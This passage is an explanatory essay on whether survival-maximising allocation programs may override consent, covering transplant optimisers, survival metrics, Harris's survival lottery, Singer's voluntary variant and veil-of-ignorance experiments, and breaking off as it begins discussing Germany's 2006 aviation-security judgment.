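# Overriding consent to save more lives: automated allocation that treats people as data or raw material

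## Survival metrics, consent and the ways a system can treat a person

An allocation optimiser is a rule or program that distributes a scarce good, or assigns burdens, to make some number as large as possible. Transplant systems use such rules because there are fewer donor organs than patients who need them. When the aim is survival, the number is a survival metric, such as lives saved or years of life gained. A moral problem arises when the plan with the highest score involves doing something to a person who has not agreed to it.

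Suppose five patients will die today without new organs. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man has come to the same clinic for his yearly check-up, and his blood type is right for all five. The surgeon asks for his organs and he says no. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, reported that everyone to whom she put this case thought the surgeon may not operate. Suppose instead that a program makes the decision, and its only instruction is to maximise the number of survivors. Five of the six people live if the surgeon operates, and one lives if not. The program follows its instruction correctly when it selects the operation, by a margin of four lives. An override means acting on a person in a way that needs their consent when they have refused or when nobody asked them. The question is whether that margin, or any larger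 one, can justify an override.

### The parts of an allocation optimiser

Such a program has four parts: records, predictions, an objective and constraints. Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, built one for donor hearts. Their records come from the United Network for Organ Sharing, which holds American transplant data, and go back to 1987. One model learns from about 60,000 past cases to predict how long a given heart would keep working in a given patient. Another learns from about 120,000 waiting-list cases to predict how long a patient would live without a transplant. The objective is the difference between the two predictions, added up over all donors:

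$$\sum_t \big[\,G(d_t, p_t) - W(p_t)\,\big]$$

Here *d* is the donor who arrives at time *t*, *p* is the patient the policy picks, *G* is the patient's predicted years of life with the new heart, and *W* is the predicted years without it. The constraints exclude patients who have an incompatible blood type or are too far away. The simplest policy gives each heart to the eligible patient with the largest *G* − *W*, or to nobody if that difference is not above zero.

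In a simulation of January 2019, this policy gained 1,317 years of life, compared with 932 under the American policy in force. Those years are predictions from the same models that were used to choose the patients, and the models are fairly weak. A model's concordance index is the share of comparable pairs of patients that it puts in the right order of survival, and guessing would score 0.5. The index is 0.600 for the model that predicts years with a new heart and 0.726 for the one that predicts years without one.

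Two hospitals with identical risk predictions can end up treating different people, because each must also choose what its allocation rule should achieve. Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, simulated 500 emergency patients competing for 50 scans and 30 monitored beds, and applied different rules to the same predictions. A rule that sent resources where they would reduce risk most, with extra weight for severe cases, scored 18 to 25 per cent higher than a rule that served everyone above a fixed level of risk. Some of that gap was built in, because Ferzana scored the rules with much the same measure of benefit that the winning rule maximised.

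### Lives, life-years and quality-adjusted life-years

The lives-saved metric counts each survivor once. Life-years gained counts the years that treatment adds. The quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, multiplies those years by a factor that runs from 0 for death to 1 for full health, as *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting* explains. Some systems also count transplants performed, a cruder measure that counts every operation the same however long the recipient lives.

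Which patients get treated can depend on which of these numbers the hospital uses. For example, a hospital might have two doses of a drug and four patients who will die without it. Patients A and B need one dose each, while C and D each need both.

| Who gets the drug | Lives saved | Life-years gained | Quality factor | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 8 (4 each) | 0.9 | 7.2 |
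| C | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| D | 1 | 15 | 0.9 | 13.5 |

Given the same medical facts, a program gives the drug to A and B if it counts lives, to C if it counts life-years, and to D if it counts quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). D comes ahead of C under QALYs because C's poorer health halves the value of each of C's years.

Saving the most lives has the broadest support. *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* describes it as a principle with wide acceptance across ethical theories, and quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's reason: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." The case for QALYs starts from a single patient, who does well to choose the treatment that offers more of them. That patient bears both the losses and the gains. But in a central system, as *Maximum Matchings in Graphs for Allocating Kidney Paired Donation* (2017) points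 out, some people get the extra years and others do not, so a choice that is rational for one person may be inequitable across many.

The ranking of real policies can also depend on the measure used. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) scored heart policies on six measures in a simulation of April to December 2019. A policy that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain produced 10.21 life-years per donor, against 4.53 for the American policy. One-year survival among waiting patients was almost the same, at 87.4 and 87.3 per cent respectively. Among patients whose blood type or antibodies make them hard to match, 58.5 per cent got a heart under the American policy, against 56.2 per cent under the other policy.

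The same study asked 26 people from academic communities to choose between pairs of imaginary results, and used their answers to estimate how much each measure mattered to them. On average, life-years received a weight of 0.37 and waiting-list survival 0.28, and the remaining 0.35 was split among three transplant rates and travel distance. The sample is small and the respondents disagreed a good deal, so these weights are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

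Sometimes the choice of metric makes little difference. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* simulated rules for allocating ventilators and found that the rules that saved more lives also saved more life-years on average. A rule that prioritized patients by age did best on both measures.

### Where consent can enter the program

None of the six measures in the heart study records whether anyone consented, but refusals do affect the scores. American transplant centres may decline a heart offered to them, and when Anagnostides and colleagues simulated a system in which they could not, the years gained rose by roughly 23 per cent. Those refusals came from hospitals and did not involve patients' consent, but a program that counts only years would also record a patient's refusal only as a lower score.

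The program can handle the young man's consent in three ways. One is to ignore it. Operating then scores 5 and not operating scores 1, so the program overrides his consent for a net gain of four lives.

Or the program can put a price on it, by subtracting a penalty *L* for each override:

$$\text{score} = \text{survivors} - L \times \text{overrides}$$

Operating now scores 5 − *L* and not operating still scores 1, so the override goes ahead whenever *L* is below four. Designers already use such penalties for other concerns. Ferzana's simulation, for example, deducts points when severely ill patients go without.

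Consent can instead be a constraint. The program then deletes every plan that lacks the needed consent before it compares scores, so operating on the young man is never an option, whatever the size of *L*.

Some consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, in effect set a finite penalty for killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry describes a theory on which one killing is worse than five deaths that involve no killing. In the formula above, a killing counts as one lost life plus the penalty, so this theory sets *L* above four. Any finite penalty is outweighed once a killing would save enough people. With *L* at 10, the program spares the young man when his organs would save five people, but not if they could somehow save twelve, where the net gain is eleven. A constraint forbids killing him whether it would save five, twelve or a million. Not everyone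 who objects to the surgeon will accept that last figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* entry notes that some philosophers think it permissible to use one person, without giving them a chance to refuse, to save a million from nuclear war, a view that works like a very large penalty.

A program that treats each override of consent as worse than the loss of any number of lives will still carry out one override to prevent two others. A side constraint forbids even this, because it is a right that limits how anyone may pursue a goal, including the goal of reducing violations of that same right. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, describes such a constraint as having priority over the greater good, so that we may pursue the good only in ways that respect it.

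### Ranked, deprived, sacrificed, used

A consent constraint blocks only acts that need consent, and whether an act needs it depends on the position a plan puts someone in.

An allocation system ranks people who compete for a scarce good. Passing over a patient for an organ does not touch their body or take anything that belonged to them, so it does not require their consent, as removing one of their organs would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry notes that a waiting list can be legitimate even when some patients demand the next organ and refuse to wait. Ranked patients may still have a complaint if the predictions about them are wrong or the metric is biased, but it concerns fairness rather than consent. Consent is required again once the program selects a patient, who can refuse the operation.

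Someone is deprived when they lose a good they already hold, such as a ventilator that is keeping them alive. How much their refusal counts depends on what holding the good entitles them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a view on which disconnecting a patient merely allows the death if the staff who disconnect the machine also connected it, and could justifiably have given it to another patient had they known at the start what they know now. On that view the patient's refusal need not be decisive, though it would be for anyone who thinks that a patient, once connected, has a right to stay connected.

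A person is sacrificed when they are harmed as a by-product of saving others. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may throw the switch even though the one has not consented, so in common judgement a lack of consent does not by itself make the act wrong. This does not show that a by-product death is acceptable whenever it saves more lives. Kamm recalls an example from Philippa Foot, who devised the original trolley problem, in which a gas would save five patients but kill a bystander who cannot be moved. Foot thought a doctor may not use the gas. Thomson defended throwing the switch in 1985 but decided in 2008 that a bystander may not do so.

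The surgeon would use the young man on the operating table as material to save the others. Thomson tests for this kind of use by imagining that the one person goes out of existence just before the agent acts. The surgeon can then save nobody, because the organs have gone too, whereas the bystander can still save all five workers. Thomson thought the test too simple. She imagined a side track that loops back towards the five, so that only the body of the one worker stops the trolley. The test now gives the same result as in the surgeon's case, yet she believed the bystander could still permissibly turn the trolley. The test does separate the simpler cases, and consent matters most in those where the test shows that a person is being used. Removing a kidney, for example, is a donation if the person is willing but a grave assault if they have refused.

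It is less clear whether a system uses people when it learns from their records, as the heart program does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether using information about someone, or cells from their body, counts as using the person.

### Actual, presumed, hypothetical and advance consent

Actual consent is agreement a person has given. In medicine it is valid only if the person was capable of deciding, had the relevant information and chose freely. Under presumed consent, a person counts as agreeing unless they object. Hypothetical consent is the agreement someone would supposedly give under stated conditions, for instance if they knew all the facts or were perfectly rational. Advance consent is agreement to a scheme before anyone knows who will gain or lose by it.

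The young man's "no" rules out actual and presumed consent. Someone could still argue that he would have agreed had he thought about all six lives impartially, but that argument rests mostly on the requirement of impartiality. He might also have joined a scheme years earlier, such as John Harris's proposed survival lottery, when he was as likely to need an organ as to supply one. Ordinary medical ethics suggests that this would not bind him now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a substantial intervention on a capable adult who refuses is impermissible even if others would benefit, and even if that person had repeatedly agreed before changing their mind. The rule has an exception for severe jeopardy to third parties, presumably meant for cases such as an infectious patient. Whether five people dying of organ failure are in jeopardy in this sense, or simply stand to benefit,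 is very close to the point in dispute.

Patients who arrive unconscious have neither agreed nor refused. Doctors may then turn to instructions the patient left in an advance directive, or to a proxy who decides on the patient's behalf. An advance directive concerns the patient's own care, unlike advance consent to a scheme that sacrifices one member to save others.

Hypothetical consent is the easiest kind to automate. The same encyclopedia entry describes future cases in which patients refuse treatments that reliable algorithms or language models predict they would be glad to have had. A designer could accept such a prediction in place of a patient's signed consent. The program would still have a consent constraint, but the number of plans it excluded would depend on the model's predictions.

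### Three families of moral theory

Consequentialism is the view that an act or rule is right if its results are at least as good as those of any alternative. Act consequentialists apply this test to each act, while rule consequentialists apply it to general rules and then judge acts by those rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists versions that count happiness, freedom, fairness or the violation of rights, so a program that counts only survivors applies one narrow version of the view.

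Rights-based theories hold that people have claims that limit what others may do to them, even for a good purpose. An influential version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, starts from a person's right not to have their body, labour or talents used without their consent. Its defenders often cite Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. Some regard the limit as absolute, while others think a large enough good can outweigh it.

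Contractualism looks for principles that people could justify to one another. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, following such principles is a way of being guided by what the other person has authorised. The agreement is hypothetical. The young man can object to a principle that permits taking his organs, and each of the five can object to one that permits leaving them to die, so the answer depends on whose objection is reasonable. The idea of a social contract does not automatically lead to rights. The economist John Harsanyi argued that the parties to one would choose utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that maximises welfare.

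## The survival lottery: a computer picks one person to die so that others live

The surgeon in Thomson's case kills whoever happens to be in the clinic. In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), the philosopher John Harris asked whether killing one person to save others would be acceptable if a whole society did it by impartial rules. His scheme is a strong test of the consequentialist case for overriding consent, because it removes much of what seems arbitrary in the surgeon's act but still involves killing.

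### How the lottery works

Harris assumes that surgeons have perfected organ transplants. Patient Y needs a heart, patient Z needs lungs, and nobody who has recently died can supply them. Doctors would normally say that they can do nothing. Y and Z answer that a healthy person, A, has both organs, and that if the doctors kill him, two people will live instead of one.

Y and Z admit that doctors should not drag passers-by off the street. That would give doctors too much power and spread terror, and A could fairly ask why they had picked him. So they propose a lottery in which everyone receives a number. When transplants could save two or more dying patients, and natural deaths have not supplied the organs, the doctors ask a central computer for a donor. The computer picks a suitable person at random, and the doctors kill that person and share out the organs without ever asking the donor's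 permission.

Y and Z would deny transplants to people who brought their illness on themselves, because they think it would be unjust to kill an abstemious person to save a heavy smoker with lung cancer or a drinker who has ruined his liver. Harris also considers the worry that the old, who need more transplants, would come to dominate society. He would program the computer to maintain whatever mix of ages people think best.

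Harris then imagines a planet whose inhabitants live by these rules. They might well consider a man a murderer if he ran away when his number was drawn. Harris thinks we could respect their morality, and that it would not obviously be more barbaric than ours.

One objection is that such a society sees its members as "interchangeable units", valued for keeping the number of healthy people high. Harris replies that Y and Z would want to know why A's individuality deserves more respect than theirs. This answers people who simply want individual lives preserved, since the lottery preserves more of them. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the method treats people as a supply of organs. Once Y and Z recover, the computer can draw their numbers too, and their organs can go to the next patients, just as A's went to them.

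### The odds, and what would cancel the gain

Harris's example has two recipients for each donor. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, put the figure at four or five. Take a population of one million in which 200 people a year die for want of an organ, and suppose that each donor saves four. The lottery then kills 50 people and saves 200. The average yearly risk of dying in one of these two ways falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20,000. If *H* is the number of extra deaths that the scheme causes by its side-effects, the yearly gain is

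$$200 - 50 - H = 150 - H$$

Harris suggested that the chance of being drawn might be smaller than the chance of dying on the roads, which worries few people. But he also noted that officials would have to seize unwilling people, that the terror might fade only after a long period of "education or propaganda", and that an unscrupulous programmer could rig the draw. The gain disappears once such problems cause 150 deaths a year, or three for every donor. The invented figures below show how large each problem would have to be to cancel the gain by itself.

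| What goes wrong | Size at which it cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| Fear of selection keeps people away from doctors | 50,000 people each run an extra 3-in-1,000 risk of dying that year |
| Seizures turn violent | Three officers, relatives or bystanders die for every donor taken |
| Officials or programmers misuse the draw | They kill 150 people without saving anyone |
| Transplants fail | 150 of the 200 recipients die anyway |

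Smaller failures can add up to the same total, for instance 60 deaths from avoided care, 40 from violent seizures and 50 from misuse. If a chosen person escapes and the computer cannot find a replacement in time, four patients die instead of one donor, so each escape reduces the 150 lives saved by three. Even if all 50 escaped, only as many people would die as without the lottery, unless people also died in the escape attempts.

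Consequentialists have often relied on effects like these to avoid approving of such killings. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* notes that many utilitarians expect very bad long-run consequences if people overcome their aversion to killing. In *Therapeutic Homicide*, a critique of the lottery, Sid Leiman (1983) suggested that a utilitarian could prefer a general rule protecting innocent people from any intentional attack that may kill them. Predicting bad consequences is reasonable for human societies, and a state that killed citizens at random might well frighten one person in twenty away from hospitals. But this objection depends on the size of *H*, so someone who rejects the lottery only on this ground must accept it if *H* turns out to be 20. Harris's characters also reply to the worry about distress that dying patients and their families suffer too, and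 that the lottery would reduce their number.

The lottery's benefit also depends on how survival is measured. If each recipient gains ten years and each donor loses forty, the lottery gains 2,000 life-years and loses 2,000, even though it saves a net 150 lives.

A program designed only to maximize the number of survivors would draw donors from the dying patients rather than the whole population. Someone dying of heart failure may still have healthy lungs, a healthy liver and two healthy kidneys, enough for four other patients. If the organs matched, doctors could kill 40 of the 200 dying patients and save the other 160. Forty people would die instead of 50, and no healthy person would be at risk. Each patient would have a four-in-five chance of living instead of facing certain death, and many might accept that.

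Harris considered a scheme of this kind, and had Y and Z reject it because it treats the unlucky as a class whose lives matter less. They add that once the general lottery exists, they are no longer going to die anyway, so they have as much to lose as anyone. This second argument assumes that the lottery has been adopted, which is the point in dispute. The first is better, but in this example accepting it means ten more deaths a year. The ban on helping smokers and drinkers also leads to more deaths. Harris's computer therefore already follows fairness constraints that reduce the number of lives it saves, so a defender of his lottery cannot reject a consent constraint merely because it would also save fewer lives.

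### Whether letting die is as bad as killing

Harris's case depends on the claim that doctors who let Y and Z die are responsible for those deaths in the same way they would be responsible for A's. The usual defence of the doctors is that they have a strict duty not to kill and a weaker duty to save. Y and Z are willing to accept an absolute ban on killing the innocent, but they point out that they are innocent too. They argue that a doctor kills a patient if he refuses to treat him and the patient dies as a result. On this view, the doctors will kill at least one innocent person whatever they do, and can choose only how many they kill.

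The doctors might answer that people are responsible for failing to prevent a death only if they ought to have used the available means to prevent it, and that a doctor ought never to kill an innocent person. Y and Z accept the first claim, but they say the second assumes the answer to the question under discussion, whether the doctors ought to kill A.

Leiman thought Harris also made an unsupported assumption, that killing and letting die are equivalent. Leiman accepted that the difference doesn't always matter, since a mother who deliberately starves her baby does as great a wrong as one who stabs it. But suppose two men are crossing a desert, and one owns a flask that holds only enough water for one of them to reach safety. If the owner drinks it all, hardly anyone would say he killed his companion, though he plainly has if he also stabs him. Leiman thought the verdict depends on the relationships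 between the people, their motives, and whether anyone must rescue another at the cost of a life. Doctors owe their patients treatment, but that doesn't mean they owe them treatment that uses someone else's organs.

In *Killing and Starving to Death*, the philosopher James Rachels argued that our duty not to let people die of hunger is as strong as our duty not to kill them. If so, a doctor who kills A to save two patients breaks one duty to keep two others of the same strength. That favours the lottery if duties can be added up this way, which a believer in side constraints would deny. Rachels's claim is also easier to defend because feeding a starving person usually costs the rescuer money, whereas the lottery needs the stronger claim that a rescuer may take a third person's life.

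Leiman doubted that numbers should count at all here, and found support in Jewish law. According to the Tosefta, an early rabbinic text, if attackers threaten to kill everyone in a group unless it hands over one member, all of them must let themselves be killed rather than hand anyone over. An opponent of the lottery doesn't need a rule this strict, because the person the group protects dies in any case, whereas A would live if the doctors left him alone.

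### Intention and self-defence

In *On the Survival Lottery* (1976), J. G. Hanink looked for the moral difference in what people intend. He wrote that Y and Z cannot have A killed without intentionally seeking his death, while a physician can fail to save Y and Z without seeking theirs. Harris set out to answer this passage in *Hanink on the Survival Lottery* (1978).

Harris had anticipated this kind of argument in 1975. Y and Z can say that they do not intend A's death. They want to use two of his organs, and would gladly use artificial ones instead. Leiman compared this to a gunman who shoots a sheriff through the heart and says he was only practising his aim. The comparison is fair, because if Y and Z can separate taking a man's heart from killing him, almost any murderer can make a similar separation. Hanink's objection also does not depend on whether Y and Z intend A's death. They certainly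 intend doctors to cut out his organs without his agreement, and that is enough for the charge that they use him merely as a means.

In *Harris's Modest Proposal* (1979), Green found one of Hanink's supporting examples weak. Green thought a ship's crew that cannot quarantine a man who carries a deadly, highly contagious disease, but is immune to it, arguably should expel him. The carrier is as innocent as A, so innocence alone may not protect a person from being sacrificed. But the carrier, unlike A, endangers other people.

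This difference bears on the objection Harris thought most promising, the appeal to self-defence. If I may kill A to save Y and Z, then someone may kill me to save P and Q, and many people will not agree to that. Harris found it odd to reject the lottery on grounds of self-defence when, by assumption, it gives everyone a better chance of living to old age. Y and Z also claim a right of self-defence, and say that anyone who survives because they were left to die lives on "over their dead bodies".

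Leiman answers that A has done no more to Y and Z than any other healthy person has. He is not the source of their illness, and drawing his number does not make him an attacker. If they have him killed, they are the aggressors. This seems right about self-defence as people ordinarily understand it, which permits force against the source of a threat. Y and Z need the disputed right to defend themselves by using the body of someone who is not the source.

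Leiman also complained that A has to face two lotteries. A won the first, natural lottery by being healthy, but Y and Z demanded a second because they disliked the result. If they can do that, Leiman argued, A should be able to demand a third once he loses. Green had already rejected a similar argument about an endless series of lotteries because it considered only lotteries that redistribute organs without a net gain in lives. The same reply applies here, because the second lottery replaces two or more deaths with one, while a third would only replace A's death with somebody else's.

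### Singer's voluntary scheme

Singer agreed with Harris about killing and letting die. He also argued that dying because a computer has drawn one's number is just as arbitrary as dying because one has contracted a kidney disease, so the lottery is not unfair if inflicting one arbitrary death is the only way to prevent four.

Singer proposed a voluntary version for readers who still thought the lottery violated rights. The organisers would invite people to join a kind of mutual benefit society instead of giving everyone a number. Only members could receive organs or be entered in the draw. Singer found it hard to see how someone who had joined knowing the terms could complain of unfairness or a violation of rights when the computer later selected them.

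In his view, the remaining difficulty was utilitarian. At present, people who damage their health bear most of the consequences themselves, which gives them a reason to take care. The lottery would pass those consequences to others. A member could damage his heart by eating rich food and receive a new one from somebody healthier. Eating sensibly and exercising would not make a member less likely to be drawn, and might make her more likely, because the computer would exclude people with damaged organs.

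Harris's rule against helping people who caused their own illness would restore the incentive, but Singer thought it impossible to apply. Smoking contributes to lung cancer, bronchial disease and perhaps some heart conditions, and alcohol harms more than the liver. Almost everyone eats sugar, which some evidence linked to disease of the heart, stomach, liver and kidneys. The American Heart Foundation had warned against eating more than two eggs a week. The organisers would also have to consider whether a patient wore a seat belt, worked in a coal mine, ran a stressful company or played a dangerous sport. Harris had conceded that such judgements would be "agonizingly difficult".

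The society could then either treat everyone or regulate almost everything its members did. If it treated everyone, careful members would die for careless ones, and health would decline until the scheme caused more deaths than it prevented. Singer compared the second option to Prohibition and imagined illegal cake shops making money for the Mafia. He granted that, outside the lottery, people should be free to shorten their own lives, and quoted John Stuart Mill's view that each person is the proper guardian of his own health. Under the lottery, overeating also affects others, because someone else may be killed to provide the overeater with a new heart.

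Insurers face the same problem when they pool risks, and they manage it by charging higher premiums to drivers who have accidents. Welfare states tolerate some waste because it costs only money. In the lottery, waste would raise each member's chance of being killed, and Singer did not think people would accept that. He concluded that utilitarians could not justify the scheme.

On the earlier figures, with four recipients per donor, carelessness cancels the gain only when the number of people who need organs rises from 200 a year to 800. The computer then kills 200 people to save 800, and as many die as before the scheme began. A fourfold increase is very large, and people would still fear organ failure even if a cure were available. But careless living also causes deaths that no transplant can prevent, such as those in car crashes, and each of these directly reduces the gain. Singer identified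 a real problem, but he did not estimate its size, and his argument does not support so firm a conclusion.

Green accepted Singer's point about incentives and added that the lottery would reverse natural selection and so guarantee genetic decline. This objection is weaker than Singer's, because fifty deaths a year in a million people would change a population's genes very slowly, if at all, and ordinary medicine also keeps alive people who would once have died young.

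### When a member refuses

Members of Singer's society consent in advance, unlike the people in Harris's lottery. Suppose a woman joins at 25 and the computer draws her number at 40. Four patients are waiting, and she refuses.

There is a case for holding her to the agreement. She has had fifteen years of protection, and the other members accepted the risk on the understanding that she accepted it too. If members can leave after the computer picks them, they get protection without the risk of being killed, and the scheme collapses. Expulsion would be a poor deterrent, because she would escape certain death and lose only her protection against a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000.

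But in ordinary medical ethics she has the right to withdraw her consent. Her situation has also changed since she joined. At 25 she accepted a small risk in return for a larger benefit, whereas at 40 she faces certain death and the scheme can do nothing more for her. Singer could reply that she knew what being drawn would mean. That answers a complaint that the organisers deceived her or rigged the odds, but it does not show that doctors may hold her down. She may be letting the other members down badly and still be entitled to refuse, just as someone can break a promise without giving others the right to enforce it on their body.

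Military conscription may seem to be a counterexample, since states do compel people to risk their lives. Harris acknowledged that the lottery would make saintliness compulsory, and Carolyn Morillo replied in 1976 that perhaps we already require saintliness of those eligible for the draft. Green called the comparison misleading because the draft is more reasonably understood as a risk people run to avoid a greater harm. A supporter could describe the lottery the same way, but only before the draw. After it, the person selected will die if the doctors carry out the procedure, whereas a conscript may survive and the army wants him to.

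The society could instead honour refusals and have the computer draw again until somebody agrees. If one member in a hundred were willing, it would need to ask about 5,000 people a year to find 50 donors. If it found them in time, it would save the same 200 patients without overriding anyone's refusal. But the draw would then only decide whom to ask, and the scheme would depend on people willing to die for strangers.

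### Whether better odds count as consent

Harris's original lottery asks nobody. If consent enters at all, it must be hypothetical: people would supposedly agree, since the scheme improves their chances. Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism is a general argument of this form. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, describe his model as one in which self-interested people choose without knowing who they will turn out to be, and each tries to maximise their own expected welfare. If there are *n* people and an equal chance of being any of them, expected welfare is

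$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

where *u* is the welfare of each person in turn. This is simply the average. Give everyone who survives the year a welfare of 1 and everyone who dies for want of an organ, or in the lottery, a welfare of 0. The average is 0.9998 without the lottery and 0.99995 with it, so a prudent person chooses the lottery. But on these assumptions the plan with more survivors always has the higher average. A choice behind Harsanyi's veil can therefore never disagree with the survival metric. It gives each person a selfish reason to care about the score, but it contains no information about whether anyone has agreed.

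John Rawls, the political philosopher who made the veil of ignorance famous, proposed a different rule. His choosers know less about their situation and try to make the worst outcome as good as possible. When the only outcomes are living and dying, this rule favors neither the lottery nor the present system, because somebody dies under both.

Real people also differ in ways that an equal-chance veil hides. Suppose only half the population, 500,000 people, is healthy enough to donate. Each of them then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being drawn each year. A healthy woman of twenty might have a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying from organ failure under the present system, so the lottery makes her five times as likely to die this year. She may gain when she is older. Someone with unusually good health and long-lived parents may never gain, and can reasonably object that the lottery doesn't improve his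 own odds, even if it improves the average.

Contractualists disagree about when to compare people's objections to a rule. Some compare each person's prospects when the rule is adopted. On this view, nobody could object to the lottery if it really did lower everyone's risk. Others compare what the rule eventually does to particular people, so they weigh A's death under the lottery against Y's death without it. Many contractualists compare such losses one person at a time, so four patients' objections do not add up to a larger one. The losses are then equal, and the decision depends on whether being killed for one's organs is worse than being left to die, a distinction that Harris rejected.

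The advance version also depends on nobody knowing the result. Suppose the computer draws the whole year's numbers on 1 January and seals the list. Every citizen still sees a risk of 1 in 20,000, but fifty of them already have no prospect of benefiting. If someone opened the list, it would be hard to tell those fifty that the scheme was in their interest. A defender can say that some insurance policyholders never make a claim either, but they lose only a premium, which they agreed to pay.

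### Experiments with the veil of ignorance

Psychologists have tested whether this kind of reasoning changes people's moral judgements. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) ran seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 participants in total. One used the footbridge case, in which the only way to save five people from a trolley is to push a man into its path. Participants in the veil group first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people. They said what they would want purely out of self-interest, knowing that they had a 5 in 6 chance of living if someone pushed the man and a 1 in 6 chance if nobody did. They then judged the ordinary version of the case, and were more likely to approve of pushing the man than a control group that judged only the ordinary version.

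The other experiments had similar results. *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes one in which taking a patient off oxygen would save nine earthquake victims. People who had done the veil exercise were more willing to do it. In another, participants chose between two charities, knowing that the researchers would donate $200 according to one person's choice. The money would cure two people of blindness in India or one in the United States, and the veil group chose the Indian charity much more often.

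The veil-of-ignorance exercise is unlikely to work merely by making people think about probabilities. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 735 people considered a self-driving car that can swerve and kill its passenger or drive on and kill nine pedestrians. The veil group imagined having a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, while the control group imagined a 9 in 10 chance. The veil group was more favourable to saving the nine. This comparison is not a very clean measure of the effect of impartiality, though, because the control group's odds gave them a selfish reason to prefer saving the passenger.

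The 2021 paper applied the method to a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old has arrived first, and staff are preparing him for the machine when a 25-year-old arrives. Either would live to 80 if treated. In the first study, with 414 participants, 66 per cent of the veil group thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53 per cent of the control group. In an exact replication with 1,256 participants, the difference was smaller, at 61 per cent compared with 53 per cent. Almost all of the difference in the replication came from people over 30.

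| Age of participant | Control group | Veil group |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The oldest veil group had only 37 members. The figures also exclude people who failed a comprehension question, and including them lowers the oldest group's 62 per cent to 55. The exercise does seem to reduce older people's tendency to favour the older patient, which is useful evidence about bias. But the ventilator case is very different from the lottery. The older patient is competing for a machine he does not yet depend on, so he is closer to being ranked than to being used. Of the cases described here, only the footbridge involves using someone's body without consent to save others.

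Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings lend further support to consequentialism. Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, allow that such results can count as evidence for a moral judgement, provided that the veil makes people impartial, works robustly, and leads most of them to the same answer. The ventilator results meet the last condition only in part. In the replication, 77 per cent of the veil group wanted the younger patient treated when they did not know which patient they would be, but only 61 per cent then judged treating the younger patient morally acceptable. Some people evidently thought that their selfish choice behind the veil did not settle what the doctor may do.

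Other experiments suggest that people behind a veil of ignorance are not simply maximisers. Paulo and Pölzler describe work by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked groups to agree on a rule for distributing income. Most groups chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) reports that, in later experiments about how AI systems should behave, fairness influenced people's choices even after the researchers had allowed for attitudes to risk. A right not to be killed for one's organs could be a similar minimum, but participants cannot ask for it in an experiment that offers only two options.

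It is also unclear whether people who approve of a sacrifice do so out of impartial concern for others. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* reports four experiments in which people who approved showed no greater concern for the general good in other contexts. Approval was repeatedly associated with antisocial and self-centred attitudes. The veil exercise may lead people to approve for different reasons, but a rise in approval does not by itself show a rise in impartial concern.

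Bruno and colleagues report that Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, criticised the odds in the self-driving car experiment because a participant with a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian can favour the pedestrians out of pure self-interest. Those odds are consistent with Harsanyi's reasoning, which assumes an equal chance of being each person. A separate study by Martin, Kusev and van Schaik removed the selfish reason by giving participants even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian. It also found more support for saving the larger number.

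Bruno and colleagues' first study gave 239 Italian participants dilemmas about self-driving cars. Participants began with almost no information about their position, then learned a little more, and finally learned whether they were the passenger or a pedestrian. Personal involvement reduced support for saving the greater number, and the order of the information also seemed to matter. A member of Singer's society who refuses when the computer draws her number, after agreeing to the lottery, has changed her answer for the same kind of reason. Experiments that record such a change don't settle which of her two answers the doctors should act on.

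## The hijacked-aircraft judgment and the case for rights

Harris's lottery is hypothetical, but in 2005 a German law took effect that let a minister order the killing of innocent people to save a larger number. Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act authorised the air force to shoot down a passenger aircraft that hijackers meant to use as a weapon, without requiring the consent of the people on board. Thirteen months later, the Federal Constitutional Court declared the section void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The judges rejected several common reasons for overriding consent to save more lives.

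### What section 14(3) allowed

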